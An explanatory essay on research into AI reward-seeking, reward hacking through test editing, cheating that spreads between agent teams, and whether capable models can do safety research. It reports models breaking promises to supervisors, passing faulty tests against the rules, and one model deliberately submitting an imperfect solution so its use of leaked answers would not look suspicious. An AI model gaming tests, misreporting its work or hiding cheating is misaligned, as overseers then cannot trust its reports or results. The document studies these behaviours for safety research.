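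A model that never cheats on a test may still be behaving well only to earn a high score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high score and acting on it. In a well-known early example of reward hacking, a program steered a boat in circles instead of finishing the race. The program had no concept of reward, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A coding model might notice that it could fake a passing test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and write an honest program instead. That model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking, and it would get a perfect result on a test like Gray Swan's.

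The distinction matters most when nobody is checking. A model that is honest because it expects graders to reward honesty loses that reason once it thinks the graders are gone or want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure this. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, faced the difficulty that a model serving its developer and a model serving its grader behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. So they changed what the model believed:

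1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and compared the results.

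If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival doesn't}) - R(\text{rival wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. The two preferences must conflict because, when researchers described only one authority's preference in early trials, models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users.

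Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run trained the model for capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late stages. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against a fictional EU law, the gap barely changed, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

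The researchers then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% figure was close to the late model's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%. The late model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

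Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. When Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b and let it pass tests by editing them, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

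This is the best evidence that training for capability can make behaviour worse, but it comes from a single run of one model. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The experiment also left out the safety training that models normally get before release, so it shows which way capability training pushed o3 but not how the released model behaved.

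*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) later applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence against the o3 result, since Olmo may have had a different kind or amount of training, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result might only mean the documents hadn't worked.

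Newer models also show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Mythos Preview got hold of a test's answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

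### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a theory of how such habits take hold. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that training on a wider variety of tasks with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward.

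For example, suppose a lab has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. If it runs them all in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn reward and take hold. If it spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the trick has only 100 chances, while a strategy that works in all of them still has 10,000.

Labs train models on varied tasks to make them broadly capable, but this could also encourage reward-seeking, because doing whatever the grader rewards is a strategy that works across many tasks. Doing the task well also works across many tasks, so varied training should encourage that too. Which strategy a model learns depends on how often the grader rewards something other than good work. A lab with accurate graders might get the benefits of variety without much reward-seeking, although accurate graders are hardest to build for tasks that need judgement.

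### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models with the same training can also behave differently when they are around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments run at Harvard Business School with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore broken the rules.

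When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Software marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record included a working method along with the verdict. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective than rejection if they came before the system accepted a cheat. In a team with one cheater whose work was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated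 despite a warning.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that hadn't), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

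The 94% figure comes from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models varied widely. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the problems were programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

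Part of the effect may also come from agents misunderstanding what the task required. Of the lone agents that read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 44% cheated, compared with 6% of team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Copying by GPT-4.1 fell by half when the record included an admission that the test was faulty. Some agents may have taken acceptance as a sign that the rule no longer applied.

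These experiments show that a low rate of cheating by single agents can understate the risk in a large team. If each of 100 agents independently faces a temptation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios and cheats 0.8% of the time, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them cheats. With a model like gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat could be enough to lead the other agents to cheat. The experiments don't show that capability makes behaviour worse, since nobody trained the models between conditions.

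### Whether capable models can do safety research

Even if greater capability doesn't make models behave better, it might let them do the research that makes later models safe. The labs rely on a version of this argument when they say that safety research needs strong models. The evidence that models can do this research is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer.

Checking other agents' work is the main example. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment missed one of 172 cheats, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. AI readers also confirmed which submissions counted as cheating in the study itself, without knowing which condition each came from. One researcher could not have read nearly as much. But the rules in these exercises were explicit and the cheats were usually visible in the code. Nobody has shown that a reviewer would do as well against a subtle flaw in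 a long research project. The cheating also spread even though the reviewer caught nearly all of it.

Højmark and colleagues' study shows how people and models can divide research work. A language model wrote roughly 4,600 documents for each of 24 imaginary worlds, about 110,000 in all, for the coding-style tests. The researchers wrote the descriptions of those worlds, checked each description by hand, kept revising the process and decided what would count as evidence. They also noticed that models were transferring one authority's preferences to another, and redesigned the experiment to account for it.

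Models remain weak at the second kind of work. METR rated the best recent models only "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and labs have no automatic way to score whether a new safety technique will still work on a much stronger model.

A clear score can also mislead an automated researcher. If a lab asks its agents to raise a model's TruthfulQA score, the easiest way may be to make the model more knowledgeable, which would raise its capability score too. The agents would then have done capability research labelled as safety research. By Ren and colleagues' measure, the same problem applies to QuALITY, which researchers use to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

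Reward-seeking makes this worse because an agent seeking a good grade will look for results that convince its reviewers, and in work that needs judgement, a convincing result may be wrong. Agents doing safety research therefore need to be more trustworthy than those doing most capability research, where a faster program or a higher test score is easier to verify.

Safety research could speed up and still fall behind. If capability research becomes three times as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, each step in capability will be accompanied by half as much safety research as before.
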